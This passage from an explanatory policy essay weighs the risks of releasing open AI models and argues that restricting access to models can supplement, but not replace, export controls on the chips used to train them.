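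Open models have also caused harm. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to remove their safeguards. But the harm from a new release depends on what it adds to the models already available. A model slightly better than last month's open release adds little risk, so the benefits of openness usually justify releasing it. A delay or a filtered version is easier to justify for the first open model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

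### Whether access control can replace chip control

Access control has some advantages over chip control. It can target one dangerous model without restricting ordinary computing, it takes effect within hours, and a government can reverse it just as fast. Chip controls can take a year or more to have their full effect.

Access restrictions constrain only developers who rely on a model that somebody else controls. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, complained on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* during the shutdown that Canadians couldn't use American models while loopholes still allowed the chips used to make such models to go to China. A Chinese developer with enough chips can pre-train its own base model and doesn't need permission to use Claude. It can also publish that model, and American access rules then can't keep that level of capability from anyone.

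The two kinds of control also slow different stages of training. With only chip controls in place, competitors could narrow the gap by distillation. Without chip controls, they could get enough of the hardware that is now scarce to build their own base models, even if access controls remained. Access control can therefore supplement chip control but not replace it if the aim is to hold back a rival's frontier models.

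The case for access control is stronger when the aim is to gain time against a particular danger. The developer can give a new model to hospitals, software companies and power grid operators before the public gets it, as Anthropic did on a small scale with Mythos 5. Chip rules cannot provide this early access. This works only until someone publishes a base model good enough to post-train to the same level, but chip controls can help delay that by making such a model harder to train.
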